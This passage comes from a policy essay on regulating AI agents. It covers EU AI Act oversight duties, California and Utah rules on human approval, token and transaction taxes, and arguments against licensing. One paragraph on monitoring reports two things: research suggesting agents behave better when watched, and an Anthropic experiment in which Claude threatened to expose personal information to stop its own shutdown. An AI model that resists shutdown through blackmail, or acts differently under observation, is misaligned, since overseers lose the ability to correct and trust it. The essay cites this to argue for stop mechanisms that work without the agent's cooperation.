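Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the setting and the agent's level of autonomy. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Here the provider might build in a delay before rejections go out and tell the company to have a recruiter review them during the delay.

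The provider must also enable the overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. They must be able to understand the agent's abilities and limits and watch for signs of trouble. The recruiter should know if the agent reads scanned documents badly, and should be able to see if it suddenly starts rejecting nearly everyone from one university.
2. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A warning on the screen might count, though a recruiter would soon stop reading it. Asking the recruiter to judge a few applications before seeing the agent's scores would probably work better.
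3. They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 71 out of 100 is of little use to a recruiter who doesn't know whether it measures skill or resemblance to people the company hired before.
4. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the agent at all. If the screen shows only the 20 applicants whom the agent invited, the recruiter can overrule its invitations but will never find a good applicant among the 380 rejections.
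5. They must be able to interrupt the agent with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. If the recruiter stops it after 150 rejection emails, those applicants may already have accepted other jobs. It would be safer to hold all the emails until the recruiter has finished.

Article 26 also requires the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter whose manager expects them to get through all 400 applications by lunch arguably lacks the authority and support.

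Article 14 doesn't require the recruiter to approve each rejection. Monitoring can be enough if it suits the risk. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The EU's general data protection law, which has applied since 2018, comes closer to requiring a human decision in hiring. It restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and its preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention.

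Article 14 has not yet taken effect for the hiring agent. The high-risk duties were due to apply to recruitment and the other listed uses in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment to the Act postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI that is part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the amendment postponed them to August 2, 2028.

### Where the AI Act fits agents badly

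The Act classifies a system by its intended use, and many agents have no single use. An agent that buys coffee or edits live software is normally outside the high-risk category, even if it could empty a bank account or delete a company's records. The agent that ran Anthropic's vending machine would also have been outside it. Article 14 therefore covers hiring agents, even if they move no money, but normally doesn't cover agents that can spend a company's money.

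General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft guidelines from the European Commission, published in May 2026, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses throughout its contracts, instructions and other materials. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a provider that advertised an office agent for "all your HR work" could not avoid the duties for high-risk systems by ruling out recruitment in its terms of service.

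If the provider properly excludes recruitment and a customer uses the agent for it anyway, the customer may legally become the provider. The amended Act normally requires the original provider to help such a customer by supplying technical documents, describing known failures and giving access for testing. However, the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A small company could then have all of a provider's duties, including designing the oversight measures, for an agent it did not build and can't inspect.

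Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because people deploy agents to work largely without human involvement. The Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterward. Those assumptions fit software that scores loan applications. But a hiring agent may follow different steps for each application, and a recruiter who sees only the final ranking has little chance of finding the step where the agent went wrong.

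The Act's performance standards create another problem for overseers. High-risk systems must be suitably accurate, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many of the tasks people give agents have no single correct answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. An official can check whether the agent added up a family's income correctly, but has no correct ranking to check against when the agent puts that family ahead of another. Looking for errors therefore won't settle the ranking, although many people would want an official to decide it.

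Monitoring has a more basic weakness if agents behave better when they expect to be watched, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that they sometimes do. They also describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude was running in a simulated company. Claude learned from emails that its managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they canceled the plan. An overseer who can stop an agent is most useful in this situation, but the overseer must be able to do so without the agent's cooperation.

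The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models offers some protection outside the high-risk rules. It calls for providers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control of them, including when the models have tools and can act over many steps. This applies to the model the coffee agent runs on, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for overseeing the coffee order.

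### Approval only for listed actions

A narrower rule requires approval only for listed actions, such as deletions or payments above $200. This avoids the AI Act's problem with intended use, because the duty depends on what the agent is about to do rather than what its provider designed it for. The list needs careful drafting, since an agent could split a $900 purchase into five payments of $180. A limit on the agent's total weekly spending would prevent this.

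California adopted a rule of this kind for employment on the same day Newsom vetoed AB 2575. SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Requiring corroboration is better than requiring approval because the reviewer must look at something besides the machine's recommendation, as the officers did in 1980. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the law, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. In *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the governor's office also announced a law that stops lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI.

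SB 903 would have applied the same idea to mental health care. An Assembly committee's analysis, *SB 903* (2026), said the bill responded to growing reliance on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight, which had in some cases ended tragically. The bill passed the Assembly 74–1 and the Senate 40–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Newsom vetoed it on September 30 as well.

The final text limited AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supplementary support. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) lists five kinds of work that AI could have done only if a licensed professional checked and approved it:

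- deciding on a patient's therapy;
- holding therapeutic conversations;
- assessing or diagnosing patients, recommending care or planning treatment;
- reading a patient's feelings or state of mind;
- screening patients or ranking them by urgency.

As an exception, an AI system could have talked with patients on its own if the Food and Drug Administration had authorized it for that purpose and it complied with federal health privacy law, but a professional would still have made the therapeutic decisions. AI could also have scored a standard questionnaire and sent the result to a professional, as long as it did not use the score to judge the patient's condition or how urgently they needed care.

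A common depression questionnaire shows how strict that would have been. It has nine questions and a maximum score of 27, and published tables class a score of 16 as moderately severe depression. An AI system could have added up the answers to get 16, but it would have needed a professional's approval to conclude that the depression was moderately severe, which anyone can read off the table. One question is about thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and a patient who reports them at two in the morning may need a response before a professional is free to approve one. In August, before the final amendments, the technology industry group TechNet complained that the bill would create "a clinician bottleneck" when mental health workers are scarce.

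Newsom raised a similar objection in his veto message, calling the restrictions too broad. He also mentioned the need for direct approval of routine screening results and invited further work on protecting professional judgment. He signed a more general law, AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. The law also bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed professionals.

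Nonalgorithmic defends SB 903 with an example from Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official. A counseling agent may help someone who uses it in moderation and harm someone who talks to it for more than 12 hours a day, and Nonalgorithmic argues that only a clinician can tell the two apart. But software can count the hours, and a clinician is needed to work out why the patient talks to the agent so much and what to do about it. The example therefore supports requiring clinicians to approve treatment decisions much more than it supports requiring them to approve every screening result.

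### Utah lets autonomy grow in stages

SB 903 would have required the same approval for every screening, no matter how many an agent had already done. Utah is trying rules that change as an agent builds a track record. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax specific regulations for a company that agrees to test its product under supervision.

In one pilot, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. The plan was for physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handled that class alone. Counting by class is sensible because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence that the AI will handle antidepressants well. But rarely used drugs may take years to reach 250 renewals.

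A rule could also loosen review more gradually. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

How much these stages can prove depends on the number of patients. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for a cream that usually does nothing worse than irritate the skin, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill. An error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. These figures assume that the physicians recognize every error they see.

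A new fault could go unnoticed in the later stages, when oversight is lighter. If a software update caused an error in one prescription in 100 and physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would have an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week, and would take between five and six weeks on average to see the first one. A staged rule should therefore return an agent to full approval after a major update, and should state in advance how many errors will also return it to full approval.

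The approach works best where mistakes come to light. A patient whose rash gets worse will probably complain, and the physician can then compare the outcome with the prescription. A company that uses a hiring agent can't check its rejections this way, because it never sees the rejected applicants work. It could process 500 applications without a complaint and still know very little about the agent's mistakes. To learn more, it would have to interview a random sample of the applicants the agent rejected. A law that let hiring agents earn more autonomy could make those interviews a condition.

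## The case for taxing agents' transactions and usage

A tax only requires someone to count something, such as payments or tokens, whereas licensing and human approval require someone to judge an agent or its work. An operator that pays the tax can also carry on without waiting for permission. Governments already have systems for collecting taxes. Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that tax authorities know how to collect and audit, and that even small firms are used to filing returns, whereas many would have to hire specialists to comply with new AI rules. In the US, the Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills in practice need 60 of its 100 votes.

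However, supporters want such a tax for different reasons, and a tax that serves one purpose well may be nearly useless for another.

### What the tax is for

| Purpose | What to tax | How high |
|---|---|---|
| Correct harm to others | The harmful activity, or the closest measurable substitute | Equal to the harm |
| Replace revenue lost when machines do taxed work | AI sales or profits | Enough to replace the taxes on the lost wages |
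| Pay for regulators | The companies they supervise | Enough to cover their budget |
| Slow very fast automated trade | Each order or payment | More than a typical rapid trade earns |

A company that faces a corrective tax can do less of the taxed activity, switch to something less harmful, or raise its prices. Faivre and Cen argue that even a price rise can help, because customers then buy less. But these responses reduce the harm only if the taxed activity rises and falls with it. Electricity use is a good candidate where data centers push up what their neighbors pay for power. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge large data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year.

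A tax on tokens is a poor way to address agents' mistakes. The careful coffee-buying agent costs the grocery 10 cents more per order than the careless one. If the extra money pays for tokens that the agent uses to check for earlier orders, a 10% token tax raises the cost of being careful to 11 cents and doesn't change the cost of duplicate orders. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes are a good way to address privacy loss and discrimination, which violate people's rights. And some harms hardly depend on usage. A tax on later use comes too late once a company has released a model without safeguards.

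One argument for taxing agents is that governments mostly tax work, so they would lose revenue if agents replaced workers. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). On a $50,000 salary, the employee and employer together pay $7,650 in payroll taxes, before any income tax. If an agent did the same job with $10,000 worth of tokens, a 3% token tax would raise $300, and matching the payroll taxes would take a rate of 76.5%.

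That calculation leaves out what happens to the money the employer saves. If all of it became taxable profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would collect about $9,200, though large companies often pay a much lower effective rate. The net effect on the budget is therefore uncertain, and the best recent estimates are favorable. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a working paper by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which AI improved the US budget outlook in every scenario, including one where automation displaced millions of workers. Projected federal debt in three decades was lower by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. These estimates seriously weaken the case for using an AI tax to rescue the budget, but they matter less to the case for using one to help displaced workers, who could do badly while the government's finances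 improve.

Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor in Geneva, proposed recovering lost revenue more directly, by taxing companies on the salary they would have paid a person to do a robot's work, much as Switzerland taxes homeowners on the rent their homes could earn. But in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the economist Spencer Bastani explains that it is hard in practice to tell whether a machine has replaced a worker or made one more productive. A token tax avoids this problem because it applies in both cases.

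Funding regulators takes far less money. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 fiscal year. A few large AI companies could cover that with annual fees, as tobacco companies help pay for their own regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, and the fees wouldn't require counting tokens. Dedicated fees would also address the Canary Institute's complaint that the FRONTIER Act's new office would have no money of its own.

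### Ten thousand payments of one cent

Slowing automated trade calls for a tax on each payment, and here the choice between a flat sum and a percentage matters enormously. Suppose an agent doing research pays one cent to read each of 10,000 web pages, or $100 altogether. A 0.1% tax takes 10 cents in total. A flat tax of one cent per payment takes $100 and doubles the cost. (The percentage tax comes to a thousandth of a cent per payment, so the payment company would have to add up the payments and charge the tax at intervals.)

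A flat tax on each transaction stops those that earn less than the tax. If an agent makes half a cent each time it buys something and resells it a second later, a one-cent tax makes the trade unprofitable, while a person who buys three things a day pays only three cents. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor applied similar reasoning to junk mail in 1992, when they proposed that a sender's computer do a small calculation for every email. This would hardly trouble ordinary users but would burden someone sending millions.

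A percentage tax can also discourage large trades with thin margins. The economist James Tobin proposed a small percentage tax on currency trades in the 1970s to discourage rapid speculation. A trader who expects to make $2 on a $10,000 trade won't go ahead if a 0.1% tax adds a $10 charge. The evidence on how such taxes have worked in practice comes from financial markets, where the traders and goods differ from those in agents' everyday purchases.

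The research agent could avoid most of the flat tax by paying for all 10,000 pages at once. It would then owe one cent, while the percentage tax would still be 10 cents. That is a good result if the problem was the number of payments, for instance because they overloaded a payment system. If the problem was the strain that page requests put on websites, the agent has avoided most of the tax without reducing that strain.

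Lawmakers and researchers have concentrated on other taxes. Ramzanali's list of 34 includes a token tax, a robotaxi tax and a layoff tax, but not a tax on agents' payments. Such a tax would need a reliable way to tell an agent's payment from a person's. The grocer could try to avoid it by letting the agent choose the coffee and fill in the form, then clicking the last button himself. Registering agents would help payment companies identify honest operators, but the tax would give operators trying to avoid it a new reason not to register.

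### Who collects sales tax when an agent buys something

Agents' purchases are already subject to ordinary sales taxes, and the main uncertainty is who has to collect them. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026), by Aleksandra Bal of the payment company Stripe, explains that an AI system can't owe tax because it isn't a legal person. The duty therefore falls on a company, usually the seller or the agent's operator.

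Suppose a shopper in a U.S. state with a 7% sales tax asks a shopping agent for a $100 lamp. State laws require "marketplace facilitators", such as online marketplaces, to collect the tax for the sellers who use them. Definitions vary, but a facilitator generally presents other sellers' goods and, directly or indirectly, collects the buyer's payment and passes it on. If the shopper sees several lamps and pays inside the agent's app, the app's operator probably has to collect the $7. The seller probably collects it if the app sends the shopper to the seller's checkout page.

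Operators with little business in a state are exempt. The threshold is often around $100,000 in annual sales or 200 transactions. In a state where reaching either figure is enough to end the exemption, an operator whose agents made 10,000 taxable one-cent purchases would lose it with only $100 in sales.

The EU uses a different legal device for value-added tax (VAT). In certain cases it treats an online platform as if it had bought the goods from the merchant and resold them to the customer, so the platform must charge the VAT. Bloomberg Government lists three main cases:

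- imported goods worth €150 or less;
- goods of any value that a seller based outside the EU sells to an EU consumer through the platform;
- electronic services.

An agent's operator is likely to count as such a platform if it authorizes the payment, controls important terms of the sale or arranges delivery. A company that only processes payments, advertises goods or links to the merchant's site does not count as one. So if a shopper in Madrid buys a lamp from a Spanish shop through an agent, the shop would normally still charge the VAT.

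These rules put no extra tax on using an agent, but they would make such a tax easier to collect, because an operator that already adds sales tax at checkout could add a second charge. This method would miss purchases like the grocery's coffee order. States generally don't charge sales tax on goods that a shop buys to resell, and the agent's operator may not be a facilitator anyway, because the agent fills in the wholesaler's own order form.

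### How a token tax would work

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a detailed version of the token tax. The AI provider would pay the government a percentage of what it bills for tokens. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate were 10%, the provider would owe 10 cents. It would probably try to recover this by raising prices. Providers with revenue below a certain level would be exempt.

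The tax would apply only to AI services that people buy for their own use, following economists who argue that taxes on business inputs distort production. Someone who used an agent to choose coffee for their kitchen would pay the tax, but a grocery that used one to run its business would not. This exemption would leave untaxed the work that agents do inside companies, including work that replaces employees. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own argument that tax law favors automated labor over human labor.

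The tax would go to the country where the provider bills the user. If someone in Greece used an American company's agent running on servers in Ireland, Greece would collect the tax. Taxes on profits often miss such sales because multinationals can record their profits in low-tax countries. Ramzanali adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, while a tax on tokens doesn't depend on profit.

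Usage is hard to measure. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a translation of it may take more. Irwin and colleagues would therefore set separate rates by model family and by language. Before answering, many models also produce reasoning that neither the customer nor an auditor can see. A provider could bill customers for all its tokens and report fewer to the tax authority, or run a cheaper model than it claims.

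The paper's answer is an audit in three stages, carried out mostly by the cloud companies whose computers run the models:

1. **An outside check.** The cloud company keeps its own record of token usage, without looking inside the model, and compares it with the provider's figures.
2. **A standard charge.** If the outside check fails, the authority taxes the provider on the average usage for that type of model. Norway does something similar with oil, taxing companies on an official price instead of the one they report.
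3. **An inside check.** If that fails too, the provider must let independent auditors see how the model generates its output.

Suppose the average shopping task takes 200,000 tokens, a provider reports using 50,000, and the tax is 50 cents per million tokens. The provider owes 2.5 cents if it is taxed on its report, and 10 cents if it pays a standard charge based on the average. The standard charge limits cheating, but it also penalizes providers whose agents really do need fewer tokens.

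Irwin and colleagues call the token tax highly auditable, yet they say that the first two stages are still unsolved and that only the inside check would work today. Companies will resist this check to protect their trade secrets. The record also isn't independent when an AI provider owns the cloud it runs on, as some do.

The tax looks easier to audit if it is a percentage of the bill, because an ordinary auditor can compare a provider's tax return with its customers' invoices and hardly needs to know the number of tokens. That number becomes essential if the tax is a fixed sum per token, or if a company uses its own model and bills nobody.

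Taxing computing operations directly would be easier in some ways, since governments already use measures of computing in AI law. Irwin and colleagues object that if a provider halves the computing it needs to write 1,000 tokens of website code, the tax on that code also halves, although the code replaces just as much human work. But a token tax could also halve, since a better agent might write the same site in 500 tokens. As Faivre and Cen note, a token tax also misses the electricity that companies use to train models, so it taxes only part of AI's power use.

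Open-weight models are the largest gap in a tax on token sales, because a company that runs one on its own machines buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest researching an international registry of advanced AI chips and monitoring built into the chips, but that would be a lot of surveillance just to collect a sales tax.

### Casar's bill and Cuban's proposal

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a token tax bill on August 6, 2026, with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs (U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026)). Companies that develop, modify or sell access to large general-purpose models would pay the higher of two amounts. The starting rates would be 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies (Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026)).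 Both rates would rise when unemployment exceeds 5%.

According to TaxProf Blog, Casar told the *New York Times* that charging the higher of the two amounts would stop companies from escaping the tax by changing the definition of a token. At the starting rates, though, the "token tax" would usually be based on AI revenue. A company with $1 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth the same amount would owe $30 million based on revenue, compared with $20 million based on tokens. The token amount would be higher only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue. That could happen at a company that gave away a lot of usage, if the law counted those tokens at market value.

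The unemployment trigger in PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* uses U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual unemployment count. The trigger would be simple to run because nobody would have to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. But an ordinary recession would also raise the tax, and AI could push down pay or hours for years without raising it.

All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, named after the New Deal's Works Progress Administration. The agency would award grants to local governments, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as housing construction and child care. At the starting rate, each $100 billion of taxed AI revenue would yield $3 billion, enough for 40,000 jobs if each cost $75,000 a year including benefits. Hiring a million people would take $75 billion a year, so in an employment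 crisis the program would need a much higher tax rate, much higher AI revenue, or both.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) also says the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax advantage companies get from automating them. At the starting rates, it would offset very little of that advantage. An employer that replaces the $50,000 worker saves $3,825, its half of the payroll tax, while the tax on $10,000 worth of tokens would add at most $300 to its costs. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist quoted in the same release, says the tax would raise little if the predictions of mass job losses are wrong. That isn't quite right, since AI companies would owe 2% or 3% even if nobody lost a job.

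For open-weight models, the company using the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This would close part of the gap that Irwin and colleagues worry about. It would also raise Bastani's problem again, because someone would have to decide whether an agent replaced a worker or helped one.

Mark Cuban, the billionaire investor, proposed a simpler tax in May 2026. Commercial AI providers would pay less than 50 cents per million tokens, while open-source models and AI running on people's own devices would be exempt, Digital Today reported. Cuban wants the tax to make large operators more efficient, and estimates that it could raise $10 billion a year to reduce the federal debt, according to TodayOnChain. Raising that much at 50 cents per million would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year. Google said in October 2025 that it alone was processing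 1.3 quadrillion a month, so the estimate is plausible.

At 50 cents per million tokens, Cuban's tax would double the price of a model that costs 50 cents and add 2% to the price of one that costs $25. If the coffee-buying agent used 200,000 tokens, the tax would be at most 10 cents on a $580 order. Cuban's exemptions would also give heavy users a reason to switch to open-source models, which would save them money but might not reduce electricity use.

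Support for taxing AI extends beyond progressive Democrats. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would willingly pay a 10% token tax. Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who once proposed AI licensing with Richard Blumenthal, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). But Republican Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that a tax would slow AI development and send it abroad. In September, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to tax the largest technology companies on AI and digital advertising and spend the money on worker programs and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*).

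### Taxing an agent by its record

Casar, Cuban and Kelly would tax safe and dangerous agents at the same rate, but Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, wants the rate to depend on how much harm each AI program does. He set out the idea in a 2024 lecture, published as *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025), and developed it in a law review article with Lucas Brasil Salama, Herbert Snitz and Will Thomas.

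The proposal covers "autonomous" AI, which Avi-Yonah defines as programs that learn from experience and that their programmers can't fully control. Each program would become a separate legal person for tax purposes, inside its own company. Experts would score it on an index of harms, such as how often it invents facts or how much copyrighted material went into it, and the tax on its income would depend on the score. Countries would tax it according to where its users are, because users are harder to move than servers. Avi-Yonah says that an ideal tax would raise no revenue, because the harmful behavior would stop.

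Suppose an agent earns $1 million a year, and its tax rate is 10% with a good score and 30% with a bad one. If the score is bad, the owner can save $200,000 a year by fixing the agent's faults, and can choose the cheapest way to do it. Avi-Yonah prefers this tax to the EU's approach of sorting AI into risk categories by law, because officials can revise an index as the technology changes. Like a license, the index needs accurate tests. But a wrong score costs the owner some money, while a wrong licensing decision keeps a good product off the market or lets a dangerous one on.

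Avi-Yonah models the index on the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that investors use. Those ratings are a discouraging precedent because the agencies that produce them often disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG rating agencies and found that the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. If official raters disagreed that much about agents, owners would have good grounds to contest every tax bill.

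Taxing income also misses harmful agents that make no money. The vending machine Claude ran in Anthropic's office lost money, so it would have owed nothing however badly Claude behaved. An owner could deliberately wipe out an agent's taxable profit by charging its company high fees for the model it runs on. A tax on the harm itself, such as a fixed sum for each confirmed incident, would avoid this problem, but only for incidents that someone notices and reports.

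The separate companies are a bigger problem. To get AI firms to set them up, Avi-Yonah would make a firm fully liable for any program it kept outside one. He expects every firm to comply, because a separate company limits its owner's liability, and he mentions that businesses did the same with asbestos. But in Steven Shavell's analysis, limited liability weakens the incentive to take care. A firm worth billions could put its agent in a company with $100,000, and people the agent injured could collect no more than that, while the tax went to the government. Unless the law also required each of these companies to hold enough capital or insurance, victims could be worse off than without the tax.

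## The case against all three: cost, competition and innovation

Licenses, usage taxes and requirements that a person approve an agent's work all cost operators money, even those whose agents never hurt anyone. Free-market critics would let companies deploy agents without asking permission and rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products when something goes wrong. Adam Thierer, who covers technology policy at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, made this case to a House subcommittee. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) contrasted a "regulate-first" Europe with a "try-first" America.

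Thierer's main evidence is the internet. Congress let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s, and he says the US would not have become the leader in it if 50 state computer bureaus had licensed every aspect of computing. He may be right, but the comparison with Europe doesn't show it. In 2000 the EU barred its members from requiring prior permission for online services, and its internet companies still fell behind. Europe also had many languages, separate national markets and much less venture capital, and some of its later rules may have hurt too.

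Most of Thierer's testimony attacks state AI laws, which he wants Congress to override. He would have federal bodies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, oversee the safety of the most advanced models rather than leave everything to the courts, and would give those bodies more authority and money if they need it.

### Most agents do harmless work

The businesses that use agents mostly use them for IT, internal knowledge and software. An agent that misfiles a document wastes a few hours of an employee's time, and a company that suffers from its own agent's mistakes will try to prevent them even if no law requires it.

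Suppose a country has 100,000 agents, one in 1,000 of them would cause $1 million in harm, and a license that prevents the harm costs $20,000 per agent. Licensing all of them would cost $2 billion and prevent $100 million in harm. If officials instead licensed only the 1,000 agents they judged riskiest, and these included 80 of the 100 harmful ones, licensing would cost $20 million and prevent $80 million in harm. The harmlessness of most agents is therefore a strong argument against licensing every agent, but not against licensing only the riskiest, provided officials can identify those in advance.

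The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center with corporate donors on both sides of these disputes, submitted *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025) to the White House science office. The submission argues that rules for a technology with so many uncertain uses tend to suffer from "targeting errors", prohibiting good uses while missing harmful ones. Requiring a license for every agent that can make payments would have both faults. It would cover the grocer's coffee-buying agent, even with a $600 limit, and miss a coding agent that can delete a customer's database but can't make payments.

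Officials also can't protect a use nobody has thought of yet. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner opposes a licensing system partly because no lawmaker or regulator 30 years ago expected the internet to produce thriving e-commerce markets and many small online businesses. A company refused a license can complain, but the people who would have liked its product don't know what they are missing. Officials therefore hear much more about the harm they allow than about the benefits they prevent.

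### The value of waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics also argues that if a rule imposes costs nobody can recover, regulators who pass it early give up the chance to learn whether they need it. Economists call this chance an option, and they can calculate its value.

Suppose a rule would cost companies a one-time $20 million to rebuild their products. There is a 30% chance that the agents it covers are dangerous, in which case they will do $10 million in harm a year for five years. The rule would prevent an expected $15 million in harm, so passing it now costs more than doing nothing. A better policy is to wait a year and pass the rule only if the agents prove dangerous. That has a 30% chance of costing $30 million ($10 million in harm, then $20 million for the rule), or $9 million on average.

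The result holds only if the first year's harm is small. If dangerous agents would do $100 million in harm before anyone could react, waiting would cost $36 million on average, and the rule should come first. The option argument therefore works for coffee orders and office software, but not for the catastrophes that worry supporters of licensing, because an irreversible disaster also removes the chance to learn and try again.

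The center accepts that waiting is useful only if somebody collects the evidence in the meantime, and offers commercial spaceflight as a model. In 2004 Congress temporarily barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. The center credits the policy with helping to create an industry with reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers.

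This precedent is weaker than it looks. Companies made most of their money from reusable rockets by launching satellites and cargo, which the ban on passenger rules didn't cover. Congress first set the ban to end in 2012 and then extended it several times, so a pause for learning can easily become permanent. The biggest problem for opponents of licensing is that the FAA kept licensing every launch to protect people on the ground, who, unlike the passengers, had not agreed to the risk. By that logic, the grocer should be free to let an agent risk the shop's own money, but an agent that can harm strangers might still need a license.

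### A $500,000 license

A cost that is the same for every company falls hardest on small ones. Suppose a license costs $500,000 in fees, tests and legal work, and companies keep 10% of their revenue as profit.

| Annual revenue | License as a share of revenue | License as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 500% |
| $10 million | 5% | 50% |
| $100 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% |

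The large company could recover the money from 200,000 customers by charging each of them $2.50. A small company with 200 customers would have to charge each of them $2,500 and would lose them to the large one, so it would probably never start. A volunteer who gives a model away has no revenue to cover the expense. If the license applied to each product or each major update, the small company would have to pay every time.

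The worry extends beyond libertarians. Thierer quotes Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". He also quotes Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who complained of a "complex compliance regime" in his state's AI law even as he signed it in 2024.

Thierer's source for the claim that small developers struggle with compliance is a September 2025 essay by Colin McCune, who runs government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm owns stakes in many AI startups, including Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models. In 2025 it also helped launch a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favor light regulation. Investors profit when a startup succeeds, but lose only their stake if its agent seriously harms other people. This is a reason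 to discount their view of the risks, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic in the table.

Compliance costs are hard to estimate, and studies of how regulation has affected firms give mixed results. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over a decade, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that small businesses would bear more than their share, since they produce roughly two-fifths of US output.

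### Exemptions for small firms

The usual reply is that a law can exempt small companies or ask less of them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for instance, requires continuous outside assessment only for developers with revenue above $5 billion. For them, a cost of $500,000 is at most a hundredth of a percent of revenue. The fixed-cost argument has almost no force against a rule like this, and critics who use it against every AI bill are being careless.

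A law could also set the license fee as a percentage of revenue, but the fee is only part of the cost. If the fee were $100,000 of the $500,000, the company with $1 million in revenue would still spend 40% of that revenue on tests and lawyers even if the fee were abolished. The government would have to do the testing itself, at public expense, to reduce the company's costs substantially.

But a small firm can run a dangerous agent. Ten people can connect a rented model to hospital records or to thousands of customers' bank accounts. An exemption based on revenue covers many operators that couldn't pay for the harm they cause, and Steven Shavell's argument for regulating before harm occurs is strongest for those operators. Large companies might also put their riskiest agents in small subsidiaries.

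Basing the exemption on what the agent can do makes more sense. An agent with a low total spending limit, no access to other people's records and no power to change live systems could run without a license, whoever operates it. A small company would still need a license for an agent that can empty strangers' accounts. This solves the safety problem but brings back the cost problem for some small companies, and a few of them will give up. Supporters of licensing should admit that, but a company that can't afford to test an agent that controls other people's savings probably shouldn't be running it.

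### Approving every step

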